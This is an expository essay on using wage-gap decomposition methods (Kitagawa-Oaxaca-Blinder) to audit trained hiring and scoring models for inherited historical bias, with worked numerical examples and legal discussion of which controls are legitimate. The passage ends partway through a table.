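# Auditing learned objectives for inherited historical inequities with wage-gap decomposition

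## How a pay gap is split, and what an audit of a trained model asks

The Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition is a statistical method that splits the difference between two groups' average outcomes into two parts. The *explained part* is the difference that would remain if one rule applied to everybody and the groups kept their own recorded characteristics, such as schooling or years of work. The *unexplained part* is the rest. Labour economists have used the method since the 1970s, mainly on pay gaps between men and women or between Black and white workers, but the arithmetic also works for other outcomes. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces the method using the example of two hospitals with different death rates, where the aim is to find how much of the difference comes from sicker patients and how much from the care.

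The outcome can also be the output of a machine-learning model, such as a job applicant's score or a credit limit. Firms train many such models on records of past human decisions, so when scores differ between groups, the difference may come from those records. A decomposition seems like a way to check this. It is easy to compute but hard to interpret, and much of the difficulty also arises in pay studies.

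### Where the method came from

Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published the idea in 1955. Demographers already knew that a town with many old people will have a high death rate even if its residents are as healthy as people of the same age elsewhere. They corrected for this by standardization, applying each group's death rates at each age to one common mix of ages. Kitagawa extended this by writing the difference between two rates as the sum of two parts, one due to differences in the groups' composition and the other to differences in their rates within each category. The calculation needs only a table of shares and rates, with no regression.

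Two economists, Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, each published a regression version in 1973. Regression let them handle outcomes like wages, and characteristics like years of experience that do not fall into a few categories. Neither knew of Kitagawa's paper. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, attribute this to the limited contact between the fields at the time. They also work out the conditions under which the two versions agree exactly: the outcome is yes-or-no, every characteristic is a set of categories, and the analyst fits an ordinary linear regression to the outcome. Every Kitagawa decomposition is therefore an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, but the reverse does not hold. The special case is relevant to audits because shortlisting and loan approval are also yes-or-no outcomes.

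Oaxaca and Sierminska have reservations about the three-part name because they think no single method matches it. It has still caught on as a label for the whole family of methods. They found 717 uses on Google Scholar in September 2024, more than 600 of them from after 2020.

### The formula, and one example worked through

Take two groups, A and B, and a single recorded characteristic, years of experience. Such a characteristic is a *control*: the analyst holds it equal when comparing the groups. For each group separately, the analyst fits a straight line by ordinary least squares, the standard way of finding the line that lies closest to the data:

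pay = a + b × experience

The intercept, a, is the predicted pay for someone with no experience. The slope, b, is the extra pay associated with each additional year. A line fitted this way always passes through the group's average experience and average pay, so A's average pay is exactly its intercept plus its slope times its average experience. The same holds for B.

Now work out what B's members would earn on average if A's line set their pay. That figure lies between the two real averages in the algebra, and it breaks the gap in two:

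Y_A − Y_B = b_A (X_A − X_B) + [(a_A − a_B) + (b_A − b_B) X_B]

Y_A and Y_B are the average pay of each group, and X_A and X_B are their average years of experience. The intercepts are a_A and a_B, and the slopes are b_A and b_B. The term before the bracket is the explained part, which is the difference in average experience multiplied by b_A, the extra pay per year of experience in group A. The bracket is the unexplained part, which is the difference between the two lines at B's average experience.

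Suppose members of group A average 10 years of experience and earn $10 an hour plus $1.00 for each year. Members of group B average 6 years and earn $9 an hour plus $0.80 for each year.

| | Average experience | Pay rule | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 years | 10 + 1.0 per year | 20.0 |
| Group B | 6 years | 9 + 0.8 per year | 13.8 |
| Group B under A's rule | 6 years | 10 + 1.0 per year | 16.0 |

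The whole method depends on the last row, which is calculated and doesn't describe a real group. The gap between the groups is 6.2. Moving from 20.0 to 16.0 changes only the experience, so 4.0 of the gap, or about 65 percent, is associated with experience and counts as explained. Moving from 16.0 to 13.8 changes only the rule, so the remaining 2.2, or about 35 percent, is unexplained.

Group A is the *reference group* here, meaning the group whose rule is used to value differences in characteristics. If B were the reference group, the explained part would be 3.2. Quintero and colleagues found real data in which the choice of reference group reverses the conclusion.

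The total in the bracket is meaningful, but its split between intercepts and slopes depends on where the count of experience starts. Of the 2.2, the intercepts contribute 1.0 and the slopes 1.2 (a difference of 0.2 a year, over six years). If the personnel office starts counting experience only after the fifth year, the intercepts differ by 2.0 and the slopes account for 0.2, although nobody's pay has changed and the total is still 2.2. The 1.0 therefore can't be read as a flat penalty for belonging to B, nor the 1.2 as a poorer return on experience.

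Real studies use many controls, and the explained part is a sum with one term for each. The schooling term is the difference in average schooling times A's slope for schooling, and the terms for experience and other controls are calculated the same way. Some terms can be negative. Employed American women are more likely than employed men to hold a graduate degree, so that difference in schooling contributes a negative term to a decomposition of the gender gap. The occupation term may be positive and larger. The explained part is only the net result, so it can be small because two large differences cancel.

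### How much of the American gender gap is unexplained

How much of a pay gap is left unexplained depends on which controls the analyst includes. Blau and Kahn (2017), in *The Gender Wage Gap*, followed wages from 1980 to 2010 in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has tracked a sample of American families since 1968. Women's hourly wages were roughly 80 percent of men's. By 2010, the usual human-capital variables, such as schooling and experience, explained little of the remaining gap, while differences in occupation and industry were still important. An analyst who adds occupation and industry to the human-capital controls will therefore report a smaller unexplained gap than one who doesn't, even with the same data.

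A later paper by Blau and Kahn with co-authors gives figures for the gap in median wages in 2015, corrected for the fact that only people with jobs have wages. Economists usually work with the logarithm of wages, and the raw gap was 0.242 log points, which means that women earned about 21.5 percent less than men. After controls that included education and actual work experience, 0.206 log points, or about 85 percent of the gap, remained unexplained.

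Figures for 2025 are also available, but they do not split the gap. The Economic Policy Institute's *The gender pay gap widened slightly in 2025* (2026) reports that women earned 18.6 percent less an hour than men, after controlling for race and ethnicity, education, age, marital status and state. The Institute for Women's Policy Research reports that women in full-time work earned 82.1 cents a week for each dollar that men earned, a raw gap of 17.9 percent. Subtracting the adjusted gap from the raw one does not show how much the controls explain, because one figure is for hourly pay and the other is for the weekly earnings of full-time workers. The result would imply that the controls explain a negative amount. Both parts of a split have to come from the same group of people and the same measure of pay.

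The U.S. Census Bureau (2024) defines the "unexplained" part of the pay gap as the share that differences in field of study, occupation and industry, or hours and weeks worked do not explain. The amount each of these factors explains can vary between groups. The Bureau found that hours and weeks worked accounted for 26.4 percent of the gap among people with certificates, but 11.3 percent among graduates of the most selective bachelor's programmes.

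Even with the list fixed, the split depends on how finely the analyst measures each item. Many older studies used *potential* experience, a rough measure that ignores career interruptions and explains less of the gender gap than years actually worked. Most studies reduce a career to a few variables, such as years of experience and one of twenty or thirty broad occupations. In *Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models*, Vafa, Athey and Blei (2024) used the whole sequence of jobs instead. To make that manageable, they took CAREER, a model already trained on 24 million résumés to predict a person's next job, and adapted it to the family survey's data for 1990 to 2019. Career history consistently explained more of the gap than the standard variables did.

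Both analyses describe the same labour market. Only the record of people's careers became more detailed, so it would be odd to say that employers became fairer.

### What the two parts do not mean

Oaxaca went too far in 1973 when he read the unexplained part of the pay gap, the part that came from differing coefficients, as an estimate of discrimination against women. Most people still read "unexplained" this way when they first meet the word. IZA World of Labor's *Identifying and measuring economic discrimination* treats a significant unexplained part as a possible sign of discrimination, which seems about right. It can be no more than a sign because, by that paper's definition, the unexplained part includes differences in the returns to unobservable variables as well as observable ones. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, which applies the method to ethnic and gender gaps in Britain,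 similarly defines the unexplained part as differences in how characteristics are associated with mental health, plus the contribution of whatever the survey did not observe.

The unexplained 2.2 dollars is neither an upper nor a lower limit on discrimination. If members of A work nights more often, nights pay extra, and the file has no column for shifts, then some of the 2.2 is night pay. If members of B have better qualifications of a kind that nobody recorded, equal treatment would have put them above 16.0, and the 2.2 understates how much they are underpaid. The explained 4.0 can also include discrimination, for example if members of B average six years rather than ten because employers turned them away in their twenties.

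The split, as it stands, cannot be read as cause and effect. Vafa and colleagues state that the unexplained gap is not a causal quantity, although its formula is the same as one that medical statisticians use for the average effect of a treatment on the people who received it. Flachaire and Picard (2025), in *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions*, also reject the causal reading, because belonging to a group is not a treatment. A doctor can give a drug to one patient and withhold it from another, but nobody can assign sex or race that way. The counterfactual behind the 16.0 does not require such an assignment, since it leaves the people as they are and changes the rule that sets their pay. Flachaire and Picard instead use the method to compare pay with the principle of equal pay for equal work. That comparison is sound, but an employer or a court cannot learn from it why the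 gap arose.

The word "explained" does more damage, I suspect, because it sounds so final.

 

A characteristic can explain a pay gap and still be the product of unfair treatment. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, attributes the gender pay gap partly to discrimination associated with occupational segregation, much of which begins before women start work. If that is right, controlling for occupation moves some of the effect of discrimination into the explained part of the gap, which is one reason the choice of controls is contested.

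*Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (Jackson and VanderWeele, 2017) discusses a finding by the economist Roland Fryer. Controlling for scores on a military aptitude test, taken in youth, shrank the gap in log wages between Black and white men by 72 percent. Jackson and VanderWeele point out that earlier inequities affected those scores. Slavery and the Jim Crow laws left Black children more likely to grow up in poor families and near worse schools, and schools more often put them in less demanding courses. A quick reading of the 72 percent figure, which would clear employers of most of the blame for the gap, leaves out this history.

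They then estimate that 66 percent of the gap would disappear if Black men had the same distribution of test scores as white men but their childhood circumstances were unchanged. Equalizing childhood circumstances alone would remove an estimated 26 percent. These are causal claims, and the 66 percent holds only if no unmeasured factor affects both test scores and wages among men of the same race, age and childhood background. An ordinary decomposition doesn't make this assumption, so it can't support a causal conclusion. A school reformer and an employer's lawyer could both cite the 72 percent, and the calculation wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

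### From pay to a trained model

*Historical labels* are past human decisions, such as hires or loan approvals, that developers use as training targets. The model learns to reproduce these decisions from applicants' recorded characteristics. If the decisions were unfair, it learns from unfair examples. There is good evidence that some hiring decisions are unfair. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes an experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with pairs of invented résumés that differed only in the name. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50 percent more likely to get a callback than those with Black-sounding names, an effect as large as that of eight more years of experience. A firm could have stored callbacks like these and trained a screening model on them.

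An auditor of that model would usually have a table of applicants' characteristics, the old decisions and the model's scores, but seldom an experiment. The scores differ by group, and saying that this difference was inherited makes two claims, that the old decisions contained an inequity and that the scores differ because of it. A decomposition can provide evidence on each claim, with the same limits it has for wages. The textbook chapter also warns that no single test is both necessary and sufficient for fairness, and that passing one does not certify a system as fair.

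The auditor examines the model's *learned objective*, which is whatever the trained model scores or pursues. In the simplest case it is a prediction target, such as the chance that a recruiter would have called an applicant back. It can also be a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or action according to how desirable it is. A *reward model* is trained on human comparisons to score outputs. People pick the better of two chatbot answers, and developers use the reward model's scores to train another model. A *value function* gives the total future reward to expect from a state under a given way of acting. For a program that plans a jobseeker's training, the state might be the person's present skills and work history, and the value would count the rewards of the next step and every later one.

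Many firms keep group membership out of the inputs, which makes the model *group-blind*. Such a model can still pick up one group's pay advantage, as the pay example shows. Suppose a firm trains a model on those pay records to suggest wages from experience alone, the groups are equal in size, and experience has a standard deviation of two years within each. The least-squares line through the pooled records is then 7.1 dollars plus 1.225 dollars for each year of experience, which is steeper than the line for either group. The people with long experience are mostly members of A, who earn more than members of B at every level of experience. Because group is not an input, the fit attributes part of that advantage to experience, which makes the slope steeper.

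The model's suggested wages average 19.35 dollars for A and 14.45 for B. This gap of 4.9 is smaller than the original 6.2, but 0.9 larger than the 4.0 that experience explained at A's rates. An auditor who decomposes the suggested wages with experience as the control will find an unexplained part of exactly zero, because a single line produced all of them. The extra 0.9, which was unexplained in the pay records, therefore counts as explained in the model's output.

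## Choosing which gap to split: past decisions, model scores or final decisions

A firm that automates its hiring has three sets of records, and the groups can differ in each. The past decisions serve as historical labels. The model's scores estimate, for instance, the chance that a recruiter would have hired each applicant. The firm then makes its final decisions, usually by accepting everyone whose score is above a cut-off. An auditor can decompose the gap in any of these with the same controls, but the results can differ a great deal. To support a claim that the model inherited an inequity, an auditor needs to compare them.

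Suppose 100 members of group A and 100 members of group B applied for jobs in the past, and the file records one characteristic of each applicant, whether they had a professional certificate. Seventy applicants in A and fifty in B had one. Recruiters hired 70 percent of the certificate holders in A and 60 percent in B. Among applicants without a certificate, they hired 20 percent in A and 10 percent in B.

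The firm trains a group-blind model on these 200 decisions. The certificate is its only input, so its best possible score for each applicant is the average hiring rate of people with the same certificate status. That rate is 79 out of 120, or 65.8 percent, for holders and 11 out of 80, or 13.8 percent, for everyone else. The firm then hires anyone who scores above 50 percent.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap | Explained by certificate | Unexplained |
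|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past decisions | 55.0% | 35.0% | 20.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Model scores | 50.2% | 39.8% | 10.4 | 10.4 | 0 |
| Final decisions | 70.0% | 50.0% | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 |

The recruiters' gap and the final gap are both 20 points, but they have different causes, so the new system did not simply inherit the old gap. Half of the recruiters' gap came from treating people with the same certificate status differently, which the new system doesn't do. The final gap is just as large because the cut-off made the certificate decisive, increasing its effect on an applicant's chance from 50 points to 100.

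An auditor who saw only the final decisions would conclude that certificates explain the whole gap and would learn nothing about the recruiters, while one who saw only the past decisions would miss the effect of the cut-off. To compare the gaps, the auditor needs to use the same applicants, controls, reference group and scale for each. Hiring rates and estimated chances of being hired are on the same scale, for example, but suggested wages in dollars and the share of people who get a raise are not.

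### Why a group-blind score leaves nothing unexplained

The unexplained part in the row for model scores is zero by construction. As with the suggested wages in the pay example, one rule produced every score. A group-blind score is a fixed function of its inputs, so an auditor who controls for all of them finds the same rule in both groups. This would be true whether the recruiters had been fair or openly bigoted, so the zero is not evidence of fairness.

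Take a firm that scores candidates for promotion with this formula:

score = 2 × test result + seniority

Both groups average 10 on the test. Group A averages 8 points of seniority and group B averages 5, because managers passed over members of B for promotion in the past. The average scores are 28 for A and 25 for B.

| Controls | Explained part | Unexplained part |
|---|---|---|
| Test and seniority | 2 × (10 − 10) + 1 × (8 − 5) = 3 | 0 |
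| Test only | slope × (10 − 10) = 0 | 3 |

With both controls, the gap of 3 is fully explained. With the test alone, it is fully unexplained, whatever the slope, because the test averages are equal. The model is the same in both rows, and neither calculation contains a mistake. The result depends on whether seniority is an acceptable control, which a regression can't settle. The formula gives members of both groups the same credit for each point of seniority, so the unexplained part can't be read in the usual way, as different treatment of the same characteristics. The 3 unexplained points come from the difference in seniority, which the auditor left out.

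*Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (Tierny, Charpentier and Hu, 2025) derives a related result for linear models. Its measure of disparity compares the whole distribution of scores between groups, including the spread as well as the average. The formula has a direct term that depends on the model's coefficient for group membership, an indirect term for differences in the average values of the other inputs, an interaction between the two, and a term for differences in the spread of scores. If the coefficient for group membership is zero, the direct term and the interaction vanish, and any remaining disparity comes through the other inputs.

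An auditor can still get a nonzero unexplained part from a group-blind score by fitting a regression of the wrong shape. Suppose the score is the square of a person's years of experience. Half of A's members have 2 years and half have 4, while half of B's have none and half have 2. The average scores are 10 and 2. Fitting a straight line to each group gives an explained part of 12 and an unexplained part of −4, as if the model favoured B, but the −4 comes entirely from fitting straight lines to a curve. An auditor who has controlled for every input of a group-blind model and still finds an unexplained part should first suspect their own regression.

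For such a model, comparing each input's weight in the score with its weight in the past decisions is more informative. Within each group, recruiters gave the certificate 50 points. In the group-blind score it is worth 52.1, because its weight includes part of A's advantage, as the weight on experience did in the pay example. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) warn in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that an algorithm formally blind to race or sex may still use a correlated proxy. The extra 2.1 points are a small example of this and add 0.4 points to the gap in scores. The addition would be larger for a characteristic more closely tied to group membership.

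### When the split of the scores repeats the split of the data

A model that does receive group membership can have a nonzero unexplained part, but this may be no more informative about the model. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, prove this in causal terms. They use a diagram called the standard fairness model, which sorts the recorded facts by their relation to group membership. *Mediators* are characteristics that group membership may influence, such as education. *Confounders* are characteristics associated with group membership but not caused by it, such as age. A gap in outcomes can arise along three paths: directly from group membership to the outcome, indirectly through the mediators, or through the confounders, which they call the spurious path.

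The direct effect for members of B is how much their average outcome would change if the decision-maker treated them as members of A while their own characteristics stayed the same. In the data, this is the unexplained part of the gap, with A as the reference group and all the mediators and confounders as controls. The explained part is the combined contribution of the other two paths. The diagram supplies the assumptions that allow a causal reading of the decomposition.

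Their theorem concerns the optimal score, which has the smallest average squared error among all scores that use group membership, mediators and confounders. For each combination of values of these variables, the optimal score is the average outcome of the people who share that combination. The direct, indirect and spurious effects of group membership on the outcome are each a difference between weighted averages of these average outcomes, so the effects on the optimal score are the same.

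In the hiring example, a model that also received group membership would give scores of 70 and 20 percent in A and 60 and 10 percent in B. Its gap would be 20 points, half explained and half unexplained, the same as the recruiters' gap. If two vendors sold the firm different software and both products fitted the data perfectly, an auditor would get the same split from each, because the split would reflect the recruiters' decisions.

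The theorem depends on assumptions that few audits can fully check. The diagram assumes that no unrecorded factors influence, for example, both education and hiring. If such factors exist, the split of the scores still matches the split of the labels, because the match involves only averages, but neither split measures causal effects. The score must also be optimal, and no model trained on limited data is exactly optimal. Finally, the score must use group membership, which many firms exclude.

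Plecko and Bareinboim use "true outcome" for the outcome being predicted, which in their hiring example is the record of whom people hired. In an audit of historical labels, "true" can only mean that the decision really happened, and a score that accurately reproduces that decision also reproduces any unfairness in it.

If developers train on something other than past decisions, the bias in those decisions may not carry over at all. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) studies decision-makers who hold one group to a different standard and who also see information missing from the file, such as how an applicant came across in an interview. A model trained to predict their decisions inherits the bias, so the more biased the decision-maker, the worse the disadvantaged group's scores. If the model is instead trained to predict job performance, using only the people who were hired,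 more bias raises that group's scores. A biased manager hires members of the disadvantaged group only when they are exceptional in ways the file doesn't show, so those hired perform better than their files suggest, and the model learns to favour their group.

They tested this with records of street stops by New York police from 2008 to 2013, which contain more than 350,000 searches. They selectively deleted searches to create versions of the data with different degrees of bias against African Americans. As the bias grew, a model that predicted whether a search would find contraband placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while a model that predicted whether police would search someone placed more of them there.

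This reversal may not hold under other conditions. Rambachan and Roth assume that performance is measured without bias, and they show that the effect on the gap can change direction if the model is group-blind and its inputs don't reveal the group. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a manager who feels threatened by competent women and hires only those who interview below average. A model trained on the performance of that manager's hires would underrate women. An auditor therefore has to know what the training labels record, and how people were selected into the data, before treating the gap in past decisions as the source of the gap in scores.

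### What a cut-off adds

Turning scores into decisions can create most of a gap. In an example from Plecko and Bareinboim, past recruiters hired 49 percent of women and 51 percent of men, and gender is the only predictor in the data. The optimal score is therefore 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man. If the company hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires all of the men and none of the women, and the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 100.

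To account for the other 98 points, they define the *margin complement*, which is the decision minus the score:

M = (1 if S ≥ t, otherwise 0) − S

Here S is the score and t is the cut-off. The margin complement M is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 for each man and 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 for each woman, a gap of 0.98. Since the decision equals S + M, any gap in decisions is the gap in scores plus the gap in margin complements. The same holds along each causal path.

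The example is extreme because everyone in a group has the same score. With many inputs, scores spread out and fewer people fall just above or below the cut-off. A cut-off can also shrink a gap. If the scores were 0.6 for all women and 0.9 for all men, the company would hire everybody. Plecko and Bareinboim call it *bias amplification* when a gap grows and *bias amelioration* when it shrinks. "Disparity amplification" is a safer name in an audit, because the arithmetic is the same whether or not the original gap was unfair.

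They also apply the method to 2018 census data on American government employees. In their scenario, a department gives a starting bonus to every new employee whose predicted chance of earning more than the median, $50,000 a year, is above 50 percent. The direct effect of gender on earnings favoured men, and the cut-off added another strong direct effect in their favour. The indirect effect through family status, education and work also favoured men, but the cut-off's addition to it was not statistically significant. Like the unexplained part of any wage-gap decomposition, the direct effect includes every difference that the recorded characteristics missed.

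For a score that isn't optimal, they add a term for poor fit, the difference between the effects of group membership on the actual score and on the optimal one. A group-blind score falls in this category even if its developers trained it flawlessly, because the optimal score uses group membership. For the 200 applicants, assuming that no unrecorded factor affects both certificates and hiring, the full account is:

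| Path | From past decisions | From leaving out group membership | From the cut-off | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10.0 | −10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Through the certificate | 10.0 | 0.4 | 9.6 | 20.0 |
| Total | 20.0 | −9.6 | 9.6 | 20.0 |

Blinding the model removed 9.6 points from the gap, and the cut-off added 9.6 back by a different mechanism. Among members of B, only those without certificates are worse off, because recruiters used to hire one in ten of them and the new system hires none.

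Some firms use a different cut-off for each group to bring the final rates closer together. Plecko and Bareinboim show that this changes only the direct path. In the hiring example, the model gives only two scores, so a lower cut-off for B would either change nothing or admit every member of B, which would turn the 20-point gap into a 30-point gap in B's favor. With more varied scores, a firm could close the gap by choosing the right cut-off for B, but it would then be treating people with equal scores differently.

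### Weak and strong business necessity

American discrimination law sometimes permits a practice that produces unequal results if the employer can show that the business needs it. Plecko and Bareinboim argue that this exception is ambiguous once a cut-off is involved, because a court could accept the difference in scores without accepting what the cut-off adds. They propose a separate rule for each causal path:

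- If business necessity does not cover the path, neither the score nor the cut-off may contribute any difference along it.
- Under *weak business necessity*, the score may differ between groups exactly as much as the outcome does along that path, and the cut-off may add nothing.
- Under *strong business necessity*, the same condition applies to the score, but the cut-off may add any amount.

Suppose a court accepts that the job requires the certificate. The 10 points that ran through the certificate in the past decisions are then permitted under both weak and strong necessity. The 9.6 points from the cut-off are permitted only under strong necessity, and the 0.4 points from the certificate's inflated weight are, strictly speaking, permitted under neither. Weak necessity is hard to meet with a fixed cut-off. One way to meet it would be a lottery in which each applicant's chance of being hired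 equals the score, but few employers would probably agree to that.

Both versions use the past outcome as the benchmark. If recruiters had put too much weight on the certificate because they knew that fewer members of B held one, the score would still pass by matching them. The test can therefore show that a system added nothing to a path, but not that the path was fair.

### Which part of the gap belongs to the system

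Kleinberg and colleagues offer a different account of a gap in scores, one that needs no causal diagram:

score gap = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h) − D(g)] + [D(t) − D(h)]

D is the difference between the two groups' averages. The function f is applicants' true productivity, g is the outcome the designers chose to predict, h is the prediction rule they aim for with the available inputs, and t is the rule that training produced. The four terms are the real difference in productivity, the effect of choosing that outcome, the effect of choosing those inputs, and the effect of the training procedure.

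When the designers choose past hires as the outcome, D(g) is the gap in past decisions. An auditor can measure this gap and estimate how much the inputs and the training changed it. But nobody observes f, so the auditor can't tell how much of D(g) was a real difference in productivity and how much the recruiters added. The part the recruiters added is what people mean by a historical inequity. Decomposing the gap in past decisions gives indirect evidence about that part, with all the weaknesses of a pay study. If the model fits the data closely, decomposing its scores as well adds little.

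A gap that first appears in the scores or the final decisions is easier to attribute. Plecko and Bareinboim examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending. They found no statistically significant direct effect of race on whether people reoffended within two years, but a significant direct effect on the tool's score. Under their assumptions, the difference in scores did not come from the outcomes. But the score may have drawn on facts missing from their data, in which case the effect would not be direct.

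Better engineering may not remove a gap that the system adds. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, study classifiers that predict the more common class too often. In one data set on diabetes, that class made up 66 percent of cases but about 74 percent of predictions. Some of this excess is unavoidable because, when the inputs are weak, the most accurate guess is usually the more common class, and any correction reduces accuracy. The rest comes from training on too few examples, which leads the model to rely too heavily on many weakly informative inputs. For a network that labelled photographs of faces as attractive or not, they removed 95 percent of the excess by discarding such inputs. They measure the share of predictions in each class rather than gaps between groups, but the same distinction is useful in an audit. A firm can fix poor training without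 a trade-off, but it has to decide whether a fairer cut-off is worth some loss of accuracy.

Auditors can also decompose a gap in error rates. In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) discuss a model that predicts hospital readmission less well for people with heart failure than for patients in general. They split the difference in performance into a part due to the patients' recorded characteristics and a part due to a different relation between those characteristics and readmission, and they compare the method to Oaxaca and Blinder's. In hiring, this method could show why a model misjudges one group more often. It gives poor evidence of inherited inequity when the labels are past decisions, because errors are then measured against what the recruiters did, and a model that copied biased recruiters perfectly would have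 an error rate of zero in both groups.

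## Deciding which controls are legitimate

In the promotion example, the unexplained gap was 3 points or none, depending on whether the auditor controlled for seniority. A control is *legitimate* if people accept group differences in it as a justification for unequal results. Lawyers and economists have argued for decades about which controls qualify, in large part because they use the same method to answer different questions.

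### Four rules, and the question each one answers

Many analysts control for everything the decision-maker saw to avoid *omitted-variable bias*, the error that arises when the controls leave out a relevant factor linked to group membership. If loan officers look at payment history, and payment history differs by race but is missing from the analyst's data, a regression can suggest discrimination where there was none. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019) describes this "kitchen sink" regression as the standard statistical test for *disparate treatment*, the American legal term for intentional discrimination. It tests whether the decision-maker treated two people who looked alike on paper differently because of their group. This is useful for auditing a recruiter but nearly pointless for a group-blind model, which doesn't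 see group membership.

Controlling for many differences between people can also hide discrimination. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes an experiment in which trained testers bargained for cars at about 150 dealerships, wearing similar clothes and following the same script. Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did. The experiment could not detect any worse treatment based on dress or behavior, so the $1,100 is arguably a lower bound.

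Ian Ayres, a law professor at Yale, would control only for qualifications when testing whether equally qualified people get equal results, whatever the decision-maker intended. A decision-maker may have considered many things that have little to do with the work, and an analyst who controls for all of them excuses any disparities they cause. The result depends on how the auditor measures qualification, so the auditor also needs to justify that measure, called the *reference qualification*.

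Other analysts exclude any control that past discrimination may have shaped, because they want to measure a group's total disadvantage, including harm that came before the decision under study. Schooling, a standard control in pay studies, can fail this test. Carruthers and Wanamaker (2016), in *Separate and Unequal in the Labor Market*, found that human capital was the main factor in the wage gap between Black and white workers in the American South in 1940. They also estimated that segregated schools of equal quality would have reduced wage inequality by 40 to 51 percent. An analyst who controlled for education in that labour market would have counted much of the effect of unequal schools as part of the explained gap. But applying this rule strictly leaves very few controls, so the result is close to the raw gap.

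An analyst can also control for people's stated preferences, such as the hours or kind of work they asked for, and then test whether people with the same preferences got the same outcomes. Bornholz and Heckman (2004), in *Measuring Disparate Impacts and Extending Disparate Impact Doctrine to Organ Transplantation*, defend controls of this kind because employment is a match between two parties, and a candidate's preferences and initiative can explain why an employer didn't hire or promote them. In *EEOC v. Sears, Roebuck* (1988), a federal appeals court accepted a version of this defence, that fewer women than men were interested in selling on commission. One objection is that people adjust what they ask for to what they expect to get. A preference stated on an application form is better evidence than one inferred from the job a person ended up in, but it still can't show what the applicant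 would have asked for in a fairer market.

The four rules treat the promotion score differently. Managers saw seniority, so an analyst testing for disparate treatment would control for it. Ayres would do so only if the firm could show that senior people do the new job better. An analyst measuring total harm would leave it out, because managers had passed over members of B in the past. Stated preferences would matter only if members of B had wanted fewer promotions.

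### The diploma in *Griggs v. Duke Power*

*Included-variable bias* occurs when an analysis controls for a variable that is not a justified basis for the decision, which hides part of the disparity. The term comes from Ayres, whose main example is a 1971 Supreme Court case. In 1955 the Duke Power Company in North Carolina began to require a high-school diploma from employees who wanted promotion. The Court cited 1960 census figures showing that 34 percent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. It found that the requirement had little relation to job performance and ruled it illegal under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law against employment discrimination. The Court found no evidence that the company meant to discriminate, but its ruling established *disparate impact*, the doctrine that a practice can be illegal because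 of its unjustified effects.

Suppose an employer had considered every man in the state, accepting all those with a diploma and nobody else.

| Control | Explained part | Unexplained part |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 points |
| Diploma | 22 points | 0 |

An analyst who controlled for the diploma would correctly report that the employer applied one rule to both races, but the lawsuit challenged the rule itself. In a passage that Jung and colleagues quote, Ayres argues that a smaller racial gap after controlling for diplomas would be consistent with the claim that the diploma requirement shut out Black workers. A screening model that relies on diplomas raises the same problem, because it will do well in any audit that controls for diplomas.

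The same mistake can hide intentional discrimination. Jung and colleagues give the example of redlining, the practice of denying mortgages to borrowers from minority neighbourhoods. An analysis that controlled for neighbourhood would show no racial discrimination, although lenders were using neighbourhoods to discriminate.

Ayres found a less obvious case in traffic stops by the Los Angeles police. According to Hutchins's report on a Harvard lecture, *Ayres uncovers hidden bias in racial stats*, the original analysts had controlled for the age, sex and complaint record of the officer who made each stop. Those characteristics may well affect what happens at a stop, but they can't justify searching one person and not another. When Ayres and his co-author removed these controls, one of the estimated disparities for Hispanic people became statistically significant. Its t-statistic, the ratio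 of an estimate to its standard error, rose from 1.54 to 7.62.

Some characteristics are relevant to a decision but get more weight than they deserve. Ayres would keep these as controls and cap their coefficients at a level the business can justify. His example is car loans made without full documentation, which may cost the lender more to arrange. The extra charge associated with such loans was more than three times a reasonable estimate of the extra cost. Controlling for documentation in an ordinary regression would treat the whole charge as justified, whereas a cap would allow for only the reasonable part. Jung and colleagues think specific caps are hard to choose and defend, and instead control only for each person's estimated risk.

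Bornholz and Heckman reject much of Ayres's approach. They argue that if an analyst throws out every variable that differs by race, race is the only explanation left, and the result measures differences between the groups' characteristics rather than discrimination. They were responding to his work on kidney transplants. Hospitals gave priority to patients whose antigens matched the donor's, which favoured white patients, partly because Black Americans were 34 percent of patients with end-stage kidney disease but a disproportionately small share of donors. Ayres would control for a nearly complete match but not for a partial one, because he thought new drugs had made partial matching much less important. Bornholz and Heckman reply that better matches still gave better medical results, and that an analyst who ignores this will mistake a medical difference for a racial one.

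They want to use productivity to decide which controls are legitimate. For a firm that means profit, and for a transplant programme it might mean years of useful life. They are also more generous about what could count, suggesting that a hospital might defend even a diploma requirement because transplant patients have to follow complicated instructions after surgery. Ayres accepts that some controls are legitimate, so the disagreement is about how much benefit a practice must bring before its unequal effects become acceptable. A court or legislature can decide that, but a statistician has no special authority to do so.

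### When the control is a result of the treatment

Labour economists call a characteristic a *bad control* when the treatment under study may have changed it. Job title is the usual example in pay studies, since an employer who underpays a group may also promote its members less often. Controlling for job title can then distort the estimated pay gap.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees in group A and 100 in group B, and half of each group is able. Clerks earn $20 an hour and managers earn $30. Able employees earn $3 more in either job, and members of B earn $2 less because they belong to B. The firm promotes all 50 able members of A and 25 of the less able. It promotes only 25 members of B, all of them able.

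| | Managers | Managers' average pay | Clerks' average pay | Average pay overall |
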